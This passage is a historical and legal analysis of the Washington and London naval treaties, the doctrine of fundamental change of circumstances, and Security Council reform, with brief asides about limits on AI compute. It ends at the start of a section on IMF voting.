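Unlike the Black Sea clauses of 1856, the Washington treaty had both a review procedure and a way out. Under Article XXI, any party that believed a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security could require the others to meet in conference, though the treaty could be amended only by mutual agreement. The League's Assembly, by contrast, could decline to take up a request under Article 19 of the Covenant.

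The second paragraph of Article XXI obliged the United States to arrange a conference as soon as possible after the treaty had been in force for eight years, to consider what changes technical and scientific developments might require. The treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, so the review was due in 1931, but the governments added it to the agenda of the London conference of 1930.

Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until 31 December 1936 and indefinitely after that, unless a party gave two years' notice. Notice from one party would end the treaty for all five, and they then had to meet within a year. This meant no party would remain bound by the limits while a rival built freely, but it also made the treaty's survival depend on the least satisfied party. Article XXII also let a party at war suspend most of its obligations, so the limits applied mainly to peacetime fleets.

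### Cruisers and carriers

The treaty limited the size of cruisers and other smaller warships but not their number. None could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, and navies soon began building cruisers up to those limits. France had warned against extending the ratios to other ships. The British foreign ministry's copy of the treaty, FCDO (1924), includes a French declaration that the ratios did not express the relative importance of each country's maritime interests.

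The 1927 Geneva conference failed to limit cruisers. Britain wanted many small ones to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) describes how Anglo-American rivalry hampered efforts to extend the limits before Japan and Germany became the main concern.

According to the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, the political scientist Hedley Bull argued that limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on aircraft carriers and submarines. Limits on compute could similarly redirect effort. The shift to carriers was partly deliberate, because Article IX let each navy convert two hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap. The American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* began as battlecruisers. Japan's *Akagi* and *Kaga*, also conversions, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in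 1941.

Before the London conference of 1930, the Japanese cabinet decided to demand 70 per cent of American tonnage both in heavy cruisers and in auxiliary ships overall, as well as 78,000 tons of submarines, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. Japan settled for about 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines at 52,700 tons. Its total auxiliary tonnage was limited to 367,050 tons against 526,200 for the United States, or 69.75 per cent. The Americans also agreed to delay their last three heavy cruisers, which would keep Japan's actual tonnage in that class near 70 per cent of theirs for most of the treaty's term.

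France and Italy stayed out of the new ratios, but all five powers agreed in the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps) not to lay down replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, with some exceptions. The three largest navies also scrapped ships ahead of schedule to reach 15, 15 and 9 capital ships.

Japan had come within a quarter of a percentage point of its overall demand, yet the treaty caused a political crisis in Tokyo. Admiral Kato Kanji, the chief of the Naval General Staff, had argued against the compromise. According to a diplomatic telegram published by the U.S. State Department, he said that Japan had already surrendered parity by accepting 70 per cent, so the United States should make the next concession. He resigned after the government signed. Opponents claimed that the government had violated the emperor's right of command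 over the armed forces, and in November 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the following year.

### From 70 per cent to parity

Kato Kanji had opposed the ratio from the start, arguing as the chief naval expert at Washington that a sovereign nation was entitled to parity and that the United States was imposing an "unequal treaty". He and Kato Tomosaburo agreed that the United States had far greater industrial power. Tomosaburo therefore wanted to limit both fleets, while Kanji concluded that Japan needed a large fleet in peacetime because it would have to win a war before American factories turned to shipbuilding.

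Tomosaburo died in August 1923, and nobody of equal authority replaced him. Earlier that year the government had approved a new defence policy, shaped by Kanji, that named the United States as the main hypothetical enemy of both the army and the navy. The cuts also damaged officers' careers. Asada notes that the Naval Academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the previous one. Three of the young officers involved in the May 15 Incident of 1932, in which the prime minister was killed, came from the classes affected by the cuts. By the end of 1934 the navy had forced several leading supporters of the treaties into retirement.

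Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the Washington Treaty, having already announced its departure from the League. The accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, called for an end to the ratio system and for the abolition or strict limitation of offensive warships. Japan had invited the other powers to give notice with it, but none agreed. When Japan's decision became known, senior officers joyfully sent the news by wireless to squadrons and naval bases, according to the Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934).

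The American secretary of state, Hull (1934), replied in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that nations should have equal security, which did not mean equal armaments. The argument was self-interested but reasonable. The US Navy had two coasts to defend and the British navy a worldwide empire, so a Japanese fleet as large as either would have dominated the western Pacific.

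Two days earlier, in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, the American ambassador in Tokyo had predicted that Japan would not start a race (Grew, 1934). He thought the Japanese had assumed that the United States would never build even the ships the treaties allowed it, but Congress had authorised a fleet of treaty strength that March. He expected Japan to compromise once the United States built those ships, since the army and navy already took about 47 per cent of Japan's budget. Japan nevertheless walked out of the next London conference in January 1936, and the limits expired at the end of the year.

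In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a treaty without ratios. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but allowed larger guns if a Washington signatory stayed out. Japan stayed out, so the gun limit returned to 16 inches. In 1938 Japan refused to say how large its new battleships would be, and the three signatories raised the tonnage limit to 45,000.

### What fixing the ratio did

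Neither the United States nor Japan laid down a battleship between the signing of the treaty and October 1937. Britain laid down only the two that the treaty specifically allowed, then started new ones in January 1937. All three had been building or planning larger ships in 1921, so the limits clearly had an effect. Goldstein and Maurer blame the limits for delaying British and American rearmament in the 1930s. Their argument is more persuasive for battleships than for the rest of the American fleet, which was below its permitted strength for years because Congress would not pay for more ships.

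The ratio also gave the treaty's Japanese opponents an easy target. Japan would probably have had a smaller navy than the United States even without a treaty, but the treaty required its government to accept this in writing. The 60 per cent figure was easy to explain to the public and looked like a ranking. Russia's grievance over the Black Sea had also been more about status than ships. The agreement by Japan's rivals not to build certain bases added a good deal to its security but was much harder to celebrate.

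Shifts in economic power do not explain Japan's demand for parity well. On the manufacturing figures given earlier, Japanese output was about 6 per cent of American output in 1929 and 13 per cent in 1938, when the United States was in recession. Japan was gaining, but a ratio based on industrial strength would still have given it far less than 60 per cent. The larger changes were in who made naval policy in Tokyo and in how far Japanese leaders believed that the United States would let its own fleet shrink.

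*A Naval View of the Washington Treaties*, an American commentary of April 1922 reproduced by Teaching American History, suggested that less naval competition might save Japan from ruin, or from having to go to war early to justify its spending. Maurer thinks the treaty left Japan in a strong strategic position that its naval leaders failed to appreciate. But Kato Kanji's objection has some force, because a peacetime limit could not stop American shipyards after war broke out. Leaving the treaty was also less obviously reckless in 1934 than it looks now, because the United States had built so little in the previous decade.

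Congress expanded the authorised US fleet by about a fifth in 1938 and by a further 70 per cent in July 1940. During the war, the United States commissioned 17 large carriers of a single class, while Japan completed only a handful of comparable ships. Limits would therefore have served Japan better than an arms race as long as it intended to avoid war with the United States. They could not have protected it for long if it kept expanding in Asia, because that expansion gave the Americans a reason to rearm.

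In late 1941 the Japanese fleet had about 70 per cent of the American fleet's strength, the ratio its planners had wanted since 1907. They expected the ratio to fall to about 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944, which gave Japan's leaders a strong reason to fight at once if they were going to fight at all.

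## The legal doctrine of fundamental change of circumstances

Japan lawfully ended the Washington Naval Treaty by giving the notice it required. The Treaty of Paris had no withdrawal clause, so Russia had to get every other signatory to release it from its obligations or else break them. International law requires parties to keep their treaties (*pacta sunt servanda*), but the doctrine of *rebus sic stantibus* ("while things stay as they are") allows an exception when circumstances have changed fundamentally.

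The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, drafted the modern version of the doctrine in the 1960s. It warned in its commentary that a state stuck with an outdated and burdensome treaty might eventually act outside the law if the other party refused to change it. The Commission expected few such cases, because most modern treaties run for short periods or let parties leave on notice, and a state that can leave can also press for better terms. It wanted a "safety-valve" for the remaining treaties that would push the other party towards a compromise. Article 19 of the League's Covenant had only allowed the Assembly to give advice.

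The doctrine is dangerous because circumstances are always changing, so almost any state can claim to be a victim of change. *Fundamental Change of Circumstances* (Schwelb, 1969) quotes the Commission's Brazilian member, Gilberto Amado, whose generation of jurists had learned to distrust "that serpent of the law". Governments had used the doctrine for very different purposes. In August 1941 the United States, not yet at war, suspended a 1930 convention on how heavily merchant ships could be loaded. In 1968 Albania left the Warsaw Pact almost seven years early, after the Soviet Union and four other members invaded Czechoslovakia.

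### The conditions in Article 62

Governments adopted the Commission's text, with small changes, as Article 62 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The article is worded as a prohibition, so a state may not use a change of circumstances to end or leave a treaty unless the change meets every condition in the article. Venezuela proposed a positive wording but withdrew it after strong opposition. Schwelb found that both Western and socialist governments wanted a narrow exception.

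The change must be fundamental, and it must affect circumstances that existed when the parties concluded the treaty. The convention doesn't define "fundamental". In *Rebus Redux*, Munnelly (1989) cites the legal scholar Toth, who considers a change fundamental if it prevents the treaty from achieving its object and purpose.

The parties must also have failed to foresee the change. Toth thought a state could still plead a change that it should have foreseen but did not. Even on that reading, slow shifts in power are hard to plead, because governments that sign a fifty-year treaty know that some economies will grow faster than others.

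The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent. A hope or motive that mattered to only one government does not count. Toth would include conditions that both sides took for granted without discussing them, such as the continued existence of a country's institutions. That makes sense, but a court would then have to work out what the negotiators had assumed but not written down.

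Finally, the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. A party cannot invoke the doctrine merely because a treaty has become a bad bargain. The words "still to be performed" also exclude treaties that the parties have already carried out. Chile raised this objection against Bolivia in 1921.

Article 62 has two exceptions. A state cannot use it against a treaty that establishes a boundary, and the Commission meant this to cover treaties that transfer territory as well as those that draw a border. It feared that without this exception, a rule intended to help peaceful change would cause dangerous quarrels. A state also cannot rely on a change that it caused by breaking the treaty or another obligation to the other parties. For example, a state that secretly rearms in breach of a disarmament treaty cannot then cite the new military balance as a reason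 to leave.

A state that believes it meets the conditions must follow the procedure in Article 65. It notifies the other parties in writing of what it plans to do and why, and normally waits at least three months. If no party objects, it may go ahead. Otherwise, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. After 12 months without one, any party can ask for a five-member conciliation commission, which has another 12 months to report. A disputed claim can therefore take more than two years and end in recommendations that neither side has to accept. A compilation by AALCO, the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization, records Turkey's complaint that the draft created new grounds for leaving treaties but no compulsory judicial procedure to balance them.

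### Free Zones and Fisheries Jurisdiction

The Permanent Court of International Justice, the world court of the League era, considered the doctrine in the Free Zones case of 1932. Treaties of 1815 and 1816, after Napoleon's defeat, had kept customs posts away from the border around Geneva so that the city could trade freely with the surrounding countryside. After the First World War, France wanted to move its posts up to the border. It argued that conditions had changed, mainly because Switzerland had introduced federal customs duties in 1849.

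According to the International Law Commission, France accepted that it could denounce the treaties only if Switzerland agreed that circumstances had changed or a competent court found that they had. Switzerland replied that the treaties had never depended on the circumstances France described, that the doctrine did not apply to territorial rights, and that France had waited too long to complain. The Court agreed with the first and last points, so it did not have to decide whether the doctrine was part of international law. It ordered France to pull its customs line back by the start of 1934.

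The dispute between Britain and Iceland, mentioned earlier in connection with unilateral denunciation, arose from a 1961 agreement. Britain recognised a 12-mile Icelandic fishing zone and promised to withdraw its trawlers from it over three years. Iceland promised six months' notice of any further extension, and either side could take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. In 1971 Iceland announced that it would extend the zone to 50 miles, and Britain sued in April 1972. Iceland refused to appear, but said in a letter that more powerful fishing fleets were endangering its vital interests and that the agreement no longer applied. Its prime minister also suggested that Iceland had accepted the Court's authority in return for a 12-mile zone, which many states, including Britain, now claimed routinely.

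The International Court of Justice (1973) accepted Article 62 as in many respects a statement of customary law, which also binds states outside the Vienna Convention, such as the United States, which has never ratified it, and France, which has never signed it. But the Court rejected Iceland's plea. It reasoned that changes in fishing might help to justify a larger zone but had not altered Iceland's obligation to let judges decide whether that zone was lawful. Iceland had also benefited from Britain's side of the bargain for a decade. The Court's summary, *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* (1973), gives the vote as 14 to 1.

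Iceland still got its way. In 1974 the Court ruled that Iceland could not impose the 50-mile limit on Britain unilaterally, but a year later Iceland claimed 200 miles, and in 1976 Britain gave way. By then much of the world was moving towards 200-mile zones. Iceland was by far the weaker state by any ordinary measure, but it had broken off diplomatic relations and threatened to close a NATO base that Britain's allies needed.

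### Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros

The doctrine faced a much harder test at the end of the Cold War. Köböl-Benda explains in *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project Case Judgment 25 Years On* that Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of locks on the Danube to generate electricity. Hungary stopped work in 1989, as communist rule was ending and environmental protests were growing. Czechoslovakia responded by preparing to divert the river on its own territory. In May 1992 Hungary gave six days' notice that it was ending the treaty. After Czechoslovakia split up, Hungary and Slovakia jointly submitted the dispute to the International Court of Justice under a special agreement of April 1993 (*Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project*, 1997).

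Hungary argued that the socialist integration that had produced the treaty no longer existed, that the project had become less profitable, and that scientists and lawyers took environmental damage much more seriously than they had in 1977. The Court found these changes insufficient. It considered the treaty an investment in electricity, navigation and flood control, and found that the political conditions of 1977 were not closely enough linked to those purposes to be an essential basis of consent. Profits might have fallen, but not far enough to transform Hungary's obligations. New environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and the treaty allowed the parties to take account of it.

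The Court found by 14 votes to 1 that Hungary had not been entitled to abandon the works, and by 11 to 4 that its notice had not ended the treaty. It also held that Czechoslovakia had acted unlawfully by putting its diversion into operation. The treaty remained in force even though both states had broken it, and the Court told Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate. Slovakia runs the power station at Gabčíkovo today, but nobody has built the dam at Nagymaros, so the joint project was never completed.

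### Racke and the aid to Suriname

The European Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, was more receptive to the doctrine in 1998. The European Community had signed a cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia in 1980 that lowered customs duties on Yugoslav goods, including wine. In November 1991, with Yugoslavia at war and breaking apart, the Community suspended the lower duties immediately, although the agreement required six months' notice before a party could end it. Racke, a German company that had imported wine from Kosovo, received a bill for the full duty and challenged the suspension.

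The judges upheld the suspension, holding that the agreement had depended on peace in Yugoslavia and on institutions able to carry out the cooperation throughout the country. Racke pointed out that trade could have continued. The judges answered that suspension did not require performance to be impossible, and that there was no point in granting preferences to stimulate trade with a country that was breaking up.

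Racke is weaker support for the doctrine than it first appears. Because the law was complex and imprecise, the judges asked only whether the Community had made an obvious mistake. The challenge came from a wine importer, not a government defending its treaty rights. The judges also excused the Community from the detailed steps of Article 65 because they did not regard them as custom, although a year earlier the International Court of Justice had noted that both Hungary and Slovakia thought the articles on procedure generally reflected customary law.

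An earlier suspension, of Dutch aid to Suriname, never reached a court. When Suriname became independent from the Netherlands in 1975, the Dutch promised it 3.5 billion guilders in development aid over ten to fifteen years. Soldiers seized power in 1980. On 8 and 9 December 1982 they arrested 16 opposition leaders and shot 15 of them. The Netherlands suspended the aid the next day and soon justified this by arguing that circumstances in Suriname had changed fundamentally. According to Munnelly, no state had previously used the doctrine in response to a treaty partner's human rights violations. Suriname replied that the aid was for economic and social development, and that its economic and social situation had not fundamentally changed.

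The Dutch had some evidence that human rights were an essential basis of their consent, since before independence their parliament had insisted on assurances that Suriname would adopt a constitution protecting them. But Suriname's answer fits the later reasoning in Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros, where the Court tied the essential basis closely to a treaty's purpose. The Dutch would also have struggled to show that their obligations had changed, because the killings did not increase the payments. They succeeded because they were the ones paying, and Suriname had no practical way to make them continue.

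### Could a power shift qualify?

A shift in the balance of power could in principle meet the conditions of Article 62. The Commission decided that general changes outside a treaty could count, but only if they altered a circumstance that was an essential basis of consent. The parties must therefore have agreed to the treaty because of a particular balance of power, which is plausible for the naval treaties but unlikely for a treaty about dams. In Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros, the collapse of the Soviet bloc, one of the largest peacetime power shifts in modern history, did not release Hungary from its dam treaty with its neighbour.

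Kulaga points out that evidence for one of the conditions can undermine another. The easiest way to prove that a balance of power was essential to a treaty is to show that the treaty mentions it, but that mention also suggests that the parties thought about what would happen if the balance changed. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty had done so. The Commission cites their conference clause, Article XXI, as the contractual equivalent of *rebus sic stantibus*. A state with such a clause would be expected to use it before turning to the general doctrine.

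The requirement that the change transform a state's obligations is probably an even bigger obstacle. In the Black Sea case, Russia's promise to keep no fleet was the same in 1870 as in 1856, and only the consequences of breaking it had changed. Most power shifts leave obligations unchanged in this way, so Article 62 gives no relief for them. An alliance is different, because a promise to defend a country becomes much more demanding if that country's enemy has tripled its army. A state that invoked changes brought about by AI would have to meet the same requirement.

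States also choose many of the policies that make them stronger. Sir Humphrey Waldock, who prepared the Commission's draft, wanted to say explicitly that a government could not rely on a change in its own policy. Other members objected that a complete change of political alignment might make an alliance unacceptable to both sides, so the article doesn't mention policy. They still agreed that a mere change of policy would not normally be enough. If Debs and Monteiro are right that dangerous power shifts mostly result from decisions to arm, the rising state would usually be relying on the effects of its own decision.

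Finland came closest to shedding old obligations because of a power shift. In 1990, as Germany unified and Soviet power declined, Finland's president declared that the reference to Germany as a possible aggressor in the country's 1948 treaty with the Soviet Union was obsolete. The government also declared that most of the limits on Finland's armed forces in the 1947 peace treaty had lost their meaning, though it kept the ban on nuclear weapons. Nobody tried to enforce the limits. According to Kulaga, some commentators count the statement about Germany as a use of Article 62, but no party wanted to contest it, so we can infer little about what a court would have decided.

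### Vital interests

An older version of the doctrine would have made it much easier for a state to cite a power shift as grounds for leaving a treaty. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius thought a state could stop performing a treaty that would lead to its ruin. In a 1911 book, the German lawyer Erich Kaufmann argued more broadly that treaties bind only until the distribution of power and interests has changed so much since signing that essential terms conflict with a state's right to preserve itself.

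The theory seems to set a high threshold. The British lawyer James Brierly remarked that unforeseen changes large enough to endanger a state's existence were so rare that they could be ignored. But the threshold's effect depends on who decides whether it has been reached. If the state that wants to leave a treaty decides for itself, the treaty binds it only for as long as it finds the treaty acceptable, and Lauterpacht's complaint about power and impunity applies.

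Earlier lawyers had often explained the doctrine by saying that every treaty contained an unwritten condition that circumstances would stay the same. The International Law Commission called this a fiction, since governments had usually given no thought to the matter, and said it encouraged subjective claims and abuse. It described its own version as "an objective rule of law" based on equity and justice, and dropped the Latin name to separate the rule from the earlier theory. Under this reading, a state's belief that its survival is at stake does not by itself establish a claim. Another state or a court must be able to check each condition against the treaty and the facts. The 1973 judgment made the distinction between objective conditions and a state's own belief slightly less clear when it described changes that "imperil the existence or vital development" of a party as the traditional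 standard.

Kulaga argues that some governments are returning to the older view. In 2016 Russia suspended an agreement with the United States on disposing of weapons-grade plutonium, saying that American sanctions and NATO's military build-up near Russia's borders were a fundamental change of circumstances. In 2017 Denmark passed a law that would let it, in a crisis, disregard the European rules on asylum applications. The minister responsible said that a state could set aside a treaty if unforeseen changes made it a serious threat to the state's existence or welfare. In 2019, speaking about the planned arrangements for Northern Ireland after Britain left the European Union, the British attorney general, Geoffrey Cox, told Parliament that a sovereign state could leave a treaty that was "no longer compatible with its fundamental interests".

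Related claims relied on domestic changes. In 2001 Poland cited its new constitution to justify ending several agreements on cultural and scientific cooperation, and most other parties accepted this or did not object. After a change of government, Kenya's National Assembly urged the government to leave the International Criminal Court, but Kenya stayed. Ecuador's constitutional court thought a new constitution justified ending an investment treaty with Chile, though the president eventually used the treaty's own withdrawal clause.

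The plutonium case is the best evidence for Kulaga's thesis, because a major power suspended a security agreement on this ground. The United States answered that continuing the agreement was in both countries' interests, and so argued partly on Russia's terms. Cox's statement and the Danish law are weaker evidence, because Cox was speaking to politicians about a treaty Britain had not yet ratified and the Danish law was a precaution. Kulaga thinks the practice so far does not show whether states want to narrow Article 62 or to weaken it.

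A more important case arose in April 2025, when India announced that it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 in abeyance after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. The treaty divides the rivers that India and Pakistan share, and it can end only through a new treaty between them. In its letter to Pakistan, India cited fundamental changes since 1960, including population growth and the need for clean energy, as well as cross-border terrorism. Pakistan rejected the move. Population growth over 65 years is hard to call unforeseen, but India is upstream and much stronger than in 1960, and Pakistan cannot compel it to exchange river data.

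### Leaving by the agreed exit

Munnelly, using a survey by the lawyer A. Vamvoukos, reports that states or courts had raised the doctrine in some form on about 50 occasions since 1955. States had invoked it in only two cases since 1968, the Icelandic and the Dutch ones. One reason is that many treaties have a withdrawal clause, which offers a simpler way to leave by giving notice, sometimes with a stated reason. Since the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, arms control treaties have usually allowed a state to leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

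| Treaty | Subject | Notice | Reason required |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Missile defences | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| CFE Treaty (1990) | Conventional forces in Europe | 150 days | Extraordinary events |
| Landmine convention (1997) | Anti-personnel mines | 6 months | A full explanation, with no set standard |
| New START (2010) | Strategic nuclear weapons | 3 months | Extraordinary events |

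The words "if it decides" let the departing state judge its own case. In effect, the parties agree in advance to something like Kaufmann's theory, with a waiting period. This is less destructive than reading the same right into every treaty, because each party knows the terms of exit when it signs and can demand more or give less in return.

The United States invoked the ABM Treaty's withdrawal clause on 13 December 2001. The treaty had limited American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles so that neither country could hope to attack the other and survive retaliation. In its notice, the United States said that other states and groups had acquired weapons of mass destruction, which jeopardised its supreme interests. The treaty ended six months later. Some commentators regard the notice as a separate claim of changed circumstances as well, but Kulaga thinks this unlikely because it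 followed the clause's wording and timetable so closely. The notice also did not mention the collapse of the Soviet Union, the biggest change since 1972. Russia called the decision a mistake, but it had no legal ground to stop the withdrawal and much less power to respond than the Soviet Union would have had.

In 2025 five countries bordering Russia gave notice that they would leave the convention banning anti-personnel mines: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in June, Finland in July and Poland in August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last in February 2026. In March the Baltic and Polish defence ministers had explained that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Because Russia had never joined the convention, the balance had shifted between the parties and an outsider, and the parties could not have fixed this by amending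 the convention among themselves.

Ukraine's position was more difficult, because a state that is at war when its six-month notice period ends remains bound until the war is over. The clause was meant to keep the ban in force when states would be most tempted to use mines. Because this clause blocked withdrawal during the war, Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention instead. It said that it had joined in very different security conditions, an argument close to the general doctrine of fundamental change of circumstances. Several other parties objected that the convention does not permit suspension.

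### Russia's suspensions

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) is a closer match for the problem of a changing balance. NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in November 1990 and gave each bloc the same ceilings, including 20,000 tanks. The Warsaw Pact dissolved the following July, before the treaty had entered into force. By 2004 six of the pact's former members had joined NATO, but the treaty still counted them in the eastern group. At a meeting in 1999, the parties had agreed to replace the bloc ceilings with national ones, and Russia had promised to withdraw its troops from Georgia and Moldova. NATO members then refused to ratify the change until Russia withdrew them.

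In July 2007 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would suspend the treaty because of "exceptional circumstances" affecting its security. Russia complained that NATO's enlargement had taken the alliance over the limits for its group and that the United States planned to station forces in Bulgaria and Romania. It also objected that the Baltic states were outside the treaty and so not bound by its limits, and that NATO members had failed to ratify the 1999 agreement. The treaty allowed withdrawal on 150 days' notice but did not provide for suspension. Russia's suspension began in December, about 150 days after the announcement.

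Russia's case was stronger here than in most of its other claims. Equality between two blocs was plainly a basis of the treaty, and one of the blocs had disappeared. But Russia accepted the treaty for years afterward, and the delay would have counted against it, as delay had against France in the Free Zones case. The parties had also negotiated a remedy, which failed because of a dispute about Russian troops. Russia withdrew completely in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended the treaty.

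New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each side inspect the other. When Putin suspended it in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the balance between the two arsenals had hardly changed. Russia accused the United States of breaking the treaty by converting some launchers and bombers in ways Russia could not verify. It also said that the security situation had changed fundamentally since 2010, because the United States was trying to defeat Russia in Ukraine and helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. Putin added that any future agreement would have to take account of British and French weapons.

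The United States called the suspension legally invalid. Russia's own invasion had done much to create the circumstances it complained of. The second exception in Article 62 covers this kind of situation, at least if the invasion breached an obligation owed to the United States. Russia said it would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers, which also restrained the United States, but it refused inspections and stopped sending most of the data that the United States used to check its compliance.

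New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty in force that limited the world's two largest nuclear arsenals.

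## Two institutions that outlived their founding balance: the Security Council and the IMF

Most of the agreements described so far ended in repudiation, withdrawal or war, but studying only failures could make it seem that every power shift ends an agreement. The United Nations (UN) Security Council, which can impose sanctions and authorise force, first met in January 1946. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that are running out of foreign currency, was agreed at a conference of 44 governments at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. Both have outlasted the European empires and the Soviet Union, and both still operate after the rise of China. The Council's rules have hardly changed, while the IMF's members have revised their voting shares repeatedly.

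### Five permanent seats

Article 23 of the UN Charter gives permanent seats on the Security Council to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, elects the other members for two-year terms. Under Article 27, any decision not about procedure needs the agreement of all five permanent members, so any of them can veto it by voting against it. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto.

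The five seats never matched the balance of power very closely. In 1945 Britain was nearly bankrupt, France was recovering from four years of occupation, and China was poor and about to return to civil war. The choice of members was based partly on the power they were expected to have later. Franklin Roosevelt hoped China would help keep order in Asia, and Winston Churchill wanted a strong France in Europe.

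The Concert of Europe operated with loose procedures and no formal veto. Japan could not block the League of Nations' 1933 report against it, and it left the organization. A permanent member of the Security Council in the same position can veto a resolution condemning it and keep its seat.

The same five states control changes to the Charter. Article 108 requires a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of all members (129 of 193), including every permanent member. A permanent member can therefore block any amendment by not ratifying it, including one that would abolish the veto.

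Smaller states disliked the veto, and in 1945 they obtained Article 109, which provides for a conference to review the whole Charter. Truthdig's opinion essay *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* complains that no such conference has met in the 81 years since. *Reviving Article 109*, by the campaign group WFM-IGP, points out that the permanent members could not veto a decision to hold one, because two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Council can convene it. However, all five permanent members would have to ratify any amendments the conference recommended.

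### One enlargement and two new occupants

The UN had 51 members in 1945 and 113 at the end of 1963, mostly because colonies in Africa and Asia had become independent. On 17 December 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15 by adding elected seats. Of the five permanent members, China voted in favour, France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five ratified the change, and it took effect in August 1965, as the United Nations' *Protocol of Entry into Force of the Amendments* (1966) records. The new states had become too numerous to ignore in the competition between Washington and Moscow, and the amendment did not change the veto.

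The enlargement did give elected members more influence. Previously, the five permanent members, if they all agreed, needed only two of the six elected members' votes. They now need four of ten, so seven elected members can block a resolution. The drafters changed the number of Council votes from seven to nine in the other articles but overlooked Article 109, which the United Nations (1968) corrected with a separate amendment.

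China's seat changed hands without a Charter amendment. The government that held it in 1945 lost the civil war and fled to Taiwan in 1949, but kept representing China at the UN for another 22 years. On 25 October 1971 the General Assembly voted by 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to recognise the government in Beijing as China's only lawful representative. The Assembly treated this as a question of who spoke for an existing member, so the amendment procedure in Article 108 did not apply and the United States, which voted against, had no veto.

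Russia took over the Soviet seat even more easily, without a vote. On 24 December 1991 President Boris Yeltsin informed the UN secretary-general that Russia was continuing the Soviet Union's membership with the support of other former Soviet republics. Article 23 still lists the "Republic of China" and the "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics".

The transfer of 1971 brought the Council closer to the actual balance of power, since it seated a government that ruled about a fifth of the world's population and had tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. The transfer of 1991 moved the Council further from that balance, since Russia inherited the full Soviet veto with only about half the Soviet population and a collapsing economy. In both cases, deciding who would occupy an existing seat was much easier than creating a new one has been since.

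### Deadlock and legitimacy

The Soviet Union and Russia have together cast more than 120 vetoes and the United States more than 80. Britain and France cast none between 1990 and 2025. On 25 February 2022, 11 members voted for a resolution against Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had begun the day before, but Russia vetoed it. The United States later vetoed several resolutions demanding a ceasefire in Gaza. Permanent members have also used force without the Council's authorization when they expected a veto, as in NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

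Since April 2022 the General Assembly has met to debate every veto within ten working days. Pakistan's ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, argues in Geo News' *Pakistan calls for abolition of veto power, opposes new permanent UNSC seats* that this makes an isolated veto harder to justify. It may, but a debate does not reverse a veto, and Russia and the United States still use theirs on the questions they care about most.

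On disputes between the great powers, the Council therefore looks close to the quiet disuse described earlier. It is still busy on other matters, and adopted 46 resolutions in 2024, many of them to run peacekeeping missions or renew sanctions. The Council's survival has been least harmful to the permanent members and most harmful to states such as Ukraine, which can't use the Council against the one country that threatens them.

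The membership is also hard to defend. No African or Latin American state has a permanent seat, and neither does India, the world's most populous country. Full-scale negotiations on reform began in the Assembly in February 2009. India, Brazil, Germany and Japan want permanent seats for themselves and more seats for Africa. A rival group led by Italy and Pakistan, Uniting for Consensus, opposes any new permanent members and proposes longer, renewable terms for elected ones. Pandey's *UNSC Reform Cannot Remain Hostage To Interests Of A Select Few Nations* describes one version under which the Council would grow to 27 members.

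In June 2026 India criticized a paper by the chairs of the talks, saying that adding only elected seats to the Council would leave the five permanent members' power untouched (ETV Bharat, *India Rejects Expansion Of Only Non-Permanent UNSC Seats*, 2026). Pakistan replies that more vetoes would mean more paralysis. In July the Assembly postponed the talks to its next session, and India's ambassador noted that 17 rounds had produced nothing (Business Standard, *UNSC reform process cannot be held hostage by divisive interests*). In September the dozen states of Uniting for Consensus again rejected new permanent seats (The Express Tribune, *Pakistan among 12 countries opposing new permanent UN Security Council seats*, 2026).

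The permanent members have not had to block Security Council reform so far, because each leading candidate for a permanent seat has a neighbour that would rather have no reform than see it succeed. Pakistan opposes India's bid, for example, and Italy opposes Germany's. Permanent seats are also hard to bargain over because they cannot be divided.

### How the IMF divides its votes

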